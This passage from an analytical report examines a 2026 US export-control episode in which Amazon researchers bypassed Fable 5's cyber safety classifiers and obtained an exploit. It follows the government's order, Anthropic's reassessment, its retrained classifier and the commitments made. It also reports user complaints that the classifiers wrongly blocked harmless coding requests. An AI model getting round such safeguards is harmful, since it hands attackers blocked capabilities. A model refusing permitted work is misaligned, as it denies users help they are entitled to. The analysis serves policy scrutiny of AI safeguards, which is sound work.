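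On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada asked a court to cancel the order. Some supporters of export controls on advanced AI also disliked it. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research (Reuters, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*).

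The order also went beyond the Amazon report by covering Mythos 5. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which has little bearing on Mythos 5 because Anthropic protected that model mainly by choosing who could use it. According to Nolan, security agencies were already uneasy about Anthropic's plans to give Mythos to more companies. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted a restriction that some officials already wanted.

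Politics may also have influenced the order. According to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Nolan describes growing hostility to the company among the president's technology advisers, while Reuters saw signs that the dispute was easing. Neither Nolan nor Reuters establishes that politics influenced the order.

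#### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* reported 54 signatures, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* later reported 126. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak allowed only the kind of code review any programmer needs. They said the order took a useful tool away from defenders while attackers kept similar ones.

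Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, reports that many of the signatories regularly use other models for security audits. This gives their comparison some weight, although people who rely on such tools also have an interest in keeping access to the best one. The signatories asked for an open and scientific process, with restrictions no broader than public safety requires, and didn't object to all regulation.

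William Wright, who runs the firm Closed Door Security and didn't sign, thought the government's reaction suggested that worries about jailbreaks were real. But he also thought that cutting off access so abruptly would create chaos for companies that depended on the model.

### Two weeks of reassessment

Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government, Amazon and other partners. Its main test compared Fable 5 with eight weaker models, all of which reproduced the one exploit in the report. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the bypass method gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution.

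The exploit doesn't fit this description very well. In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and it includes developing exploits. On a plain reading, the method therefore got at least one answer that the classifiers were supposed to block. A very simple exploit, which even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 can write, may add no danger, but that doesn't show that the classifier worked as intended.

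Anthropic then trained the new classifier. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and lets through too little detail in the rest to help an attacker. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the extra blocks on harmless coding requests added to a problem users had complained about before the suspension, which was excessive caution.

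Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced both the vulnerabilities and the exploit, so the repair may do little to keep those answers from anyone. It makes more sense as a precaution against someone using the same method to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so outsiders would also need to know how the classifier handles variants to judge how well the precaution works.

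The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's experts thought highly of the safeguards that had led the government to act. But the phrase comes from Anthropic's summary, which doesn't include a success rate or how many hours the testers spent.

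Much of the public case rests on one side's word:

| Claim | Who makes it | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities | Anthropic | The open letter makes the same claim, but doesn't report a repeat of the test |
| Eight other models can write the same exploit | Anthropic | None |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the figure is Anthropic's |
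| CAISI considers the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | The government lifted the controls, which fits but doesn't confirm it |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | Anthropic | FAR.AI's automated search also found none, using publicly known techniques |
| The jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos | The government, according to Gold | None |

The claims about weaker models should be fairly easy to check because outsiders can use several of those models. Someone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison in an afternoon if they also knew what instructions each model received and how many attempts it made. The government's claim is harder to assess because officials haven't described any test behind it.

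### The return and its conditions

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it. According to Anthropic, these partners are American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown explains that the exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not extend to Fable 5. The government was prepared to accept limits on who could use a model sooner than limits on what the model would do, which helps explain why Mythos 5 returned first.

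Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to his letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to inform it of "any malicious activity". Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer.

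Anthropic describes its commitments in more detail:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and tell the appropriate officials.
- It will share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently.
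- It will send officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them, and join the clearinghouse set up by the June executive order.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Lutnick and Anthropic describe the duty to report differently. Lutnick's phrase "any malicious activity" could cover even clumsy attempts to write a phishing email, while Anthropic promises to report only what it considers significant. Neither description sets a deadline in hours or days. Unless they have a more precise private agreement, the two sides could easily disagree again about whether Anthropic should have reported something, and how soon.

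Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Both would shorten the time between a discovery and the first check, but slow detection wasn't the problem in June. Amazon had told Anthropic promptly, and the dispute began when the government heard about the finding separately. The promise to notify officials is probably more useful, because the government would then receive Anthropic's assessment along with the bad news.

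### Changes to the safeguards since July

New claims of a bypass appeared almost immediately. On 2 July, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), in the German technology magazine t3n, reported a developer's claim that people could still evade the safeguards fairly easily and plan cybercrimes. This is one person's claim, and it may not concern the safeguards Anthropic had just repaired. Anthropic's cyber classifiers aren't meant to stop fraud, for example, which many people would call a cybercrime.

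Since then, Anthropic has mostly made its safeguards less restrictive. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update on 7 August that reduced the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model's cyber safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though it still won't develop exploits for them.

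Less than three months after the export controls, Anthropic chose to permit most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. The decision is consistent with its argument in June that finding flaws is ordinary defensive work. It shows that the company had changed what its safeguards had to prevent, though it doesn't prove the argument right. If someone submitted the Amazon report again today, only the exploit would clearly count as a failure of the safeguards.

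Anthropic also changed its 30-day data retention rule, which it had defended as necessary for investigating jailbreaks. From the autumn, it plans to phase in a system that lets business customers keep the data on cloud storage they control. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. Customers have good reasons to want this, but if a researcher reported a jailbreak in the meantime, Anthropic presumably couldn't search those customers' past conversations for it.

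### Which outcome did the evidence justify?

The Amazon report justified an additional assessment because a capable outside team had bypassed the safeguards within days of release and, in one case, obtained a working exploit. The team had left open how far the technique would go, so the assessment needed to establish whether it could give access to Fable 5's more dangerous abilities.

The public evidence that the safeguards were insufficient is much weaker. Anthropic had released Fable 5 arguing that any jailbreaks would be either narrow or very costly, and a narrow one is consistent with that argument. If the comparison with other models is accurate, the bypass also added almost no risk. The exploit would violate a strict requirement that the classifiers stop every exploit, but Anthropic published its detailed list only after the dispute. If Amazon and the government had had that list in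 June, they could at least have checked the report against it.

Anthropic objected more broadly that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It warned that the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. This argument is persuasive as a general rule, because testers keep finding jailbreaks in every company's models, but less so on the first afternoon, when nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the jailbreak was narrow.

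Officials could have defended a temporary restriction at that point, even if they thought serious danger unlikely, but withdrawing the whole product was a disruptive way to impose one. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have sent every request about software flaws to that model while the tests ran. Programmers would have lost some of Fable 5's help, but people using it to write letters or study history would have noticed no difference. It isn't known whether anyone proposed this during the 90 minutes.

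The restriction also had no end date and no stated test for lifting it. Anthropic could work on the reported technique, but it couldn't tell from the letter whether blocking 90% of attempts would be enough, or 99%, or whether the government wanted something else. The company trained a classifier, had it tested and returned the model within 19 days, less than the one-month grace period in Clymer and colleagues' example. With agreed criteria, it might have done this work while most of the service stayed open.

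### Did the parties disagree about facts or rules?

The two sides in the dispute may have largely agreed on the facts but had no shared rule for how to respond to them. The record contains stronger evidence that they lacked a shared rule than that they agreed on the facts.

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had found a way to get answers that Fable 5 would normally block, but they disagreed about what the method made possible. The government believed that it unlocked the abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic said it unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't do. This factual question is probably the most important one in the case, and the government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle it. Officials may have accepted Anthropic's comparison, or they may have kept their original view and been satisfied by the new classifier and the commitments.

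The evidence that no common rule existed is stronger. Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and the treatment of OpenAI also suggests this. After the limited preview that the government had requested, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly, despite the universal cyber jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found. Anthropic had lost its model over a jailbreak that, by its own account, was far narrower. The cases differ in other ways, since OpenAI had worked with the testers before release and the underlying models aren't equally capable, but nobody has published a rule that explains both decisions.

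A severity scale would have helped with only part of this. Under Anthropic's later draft, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating, so the company would probably have rated Amazon's finding as informational. Officials who believed the jailbreak unlocked Mythos would have rated it near the top. To use the scale together, the two sides would first have to agree on who compares the model with others, how long that may take, and what happens to the product in the meantime.
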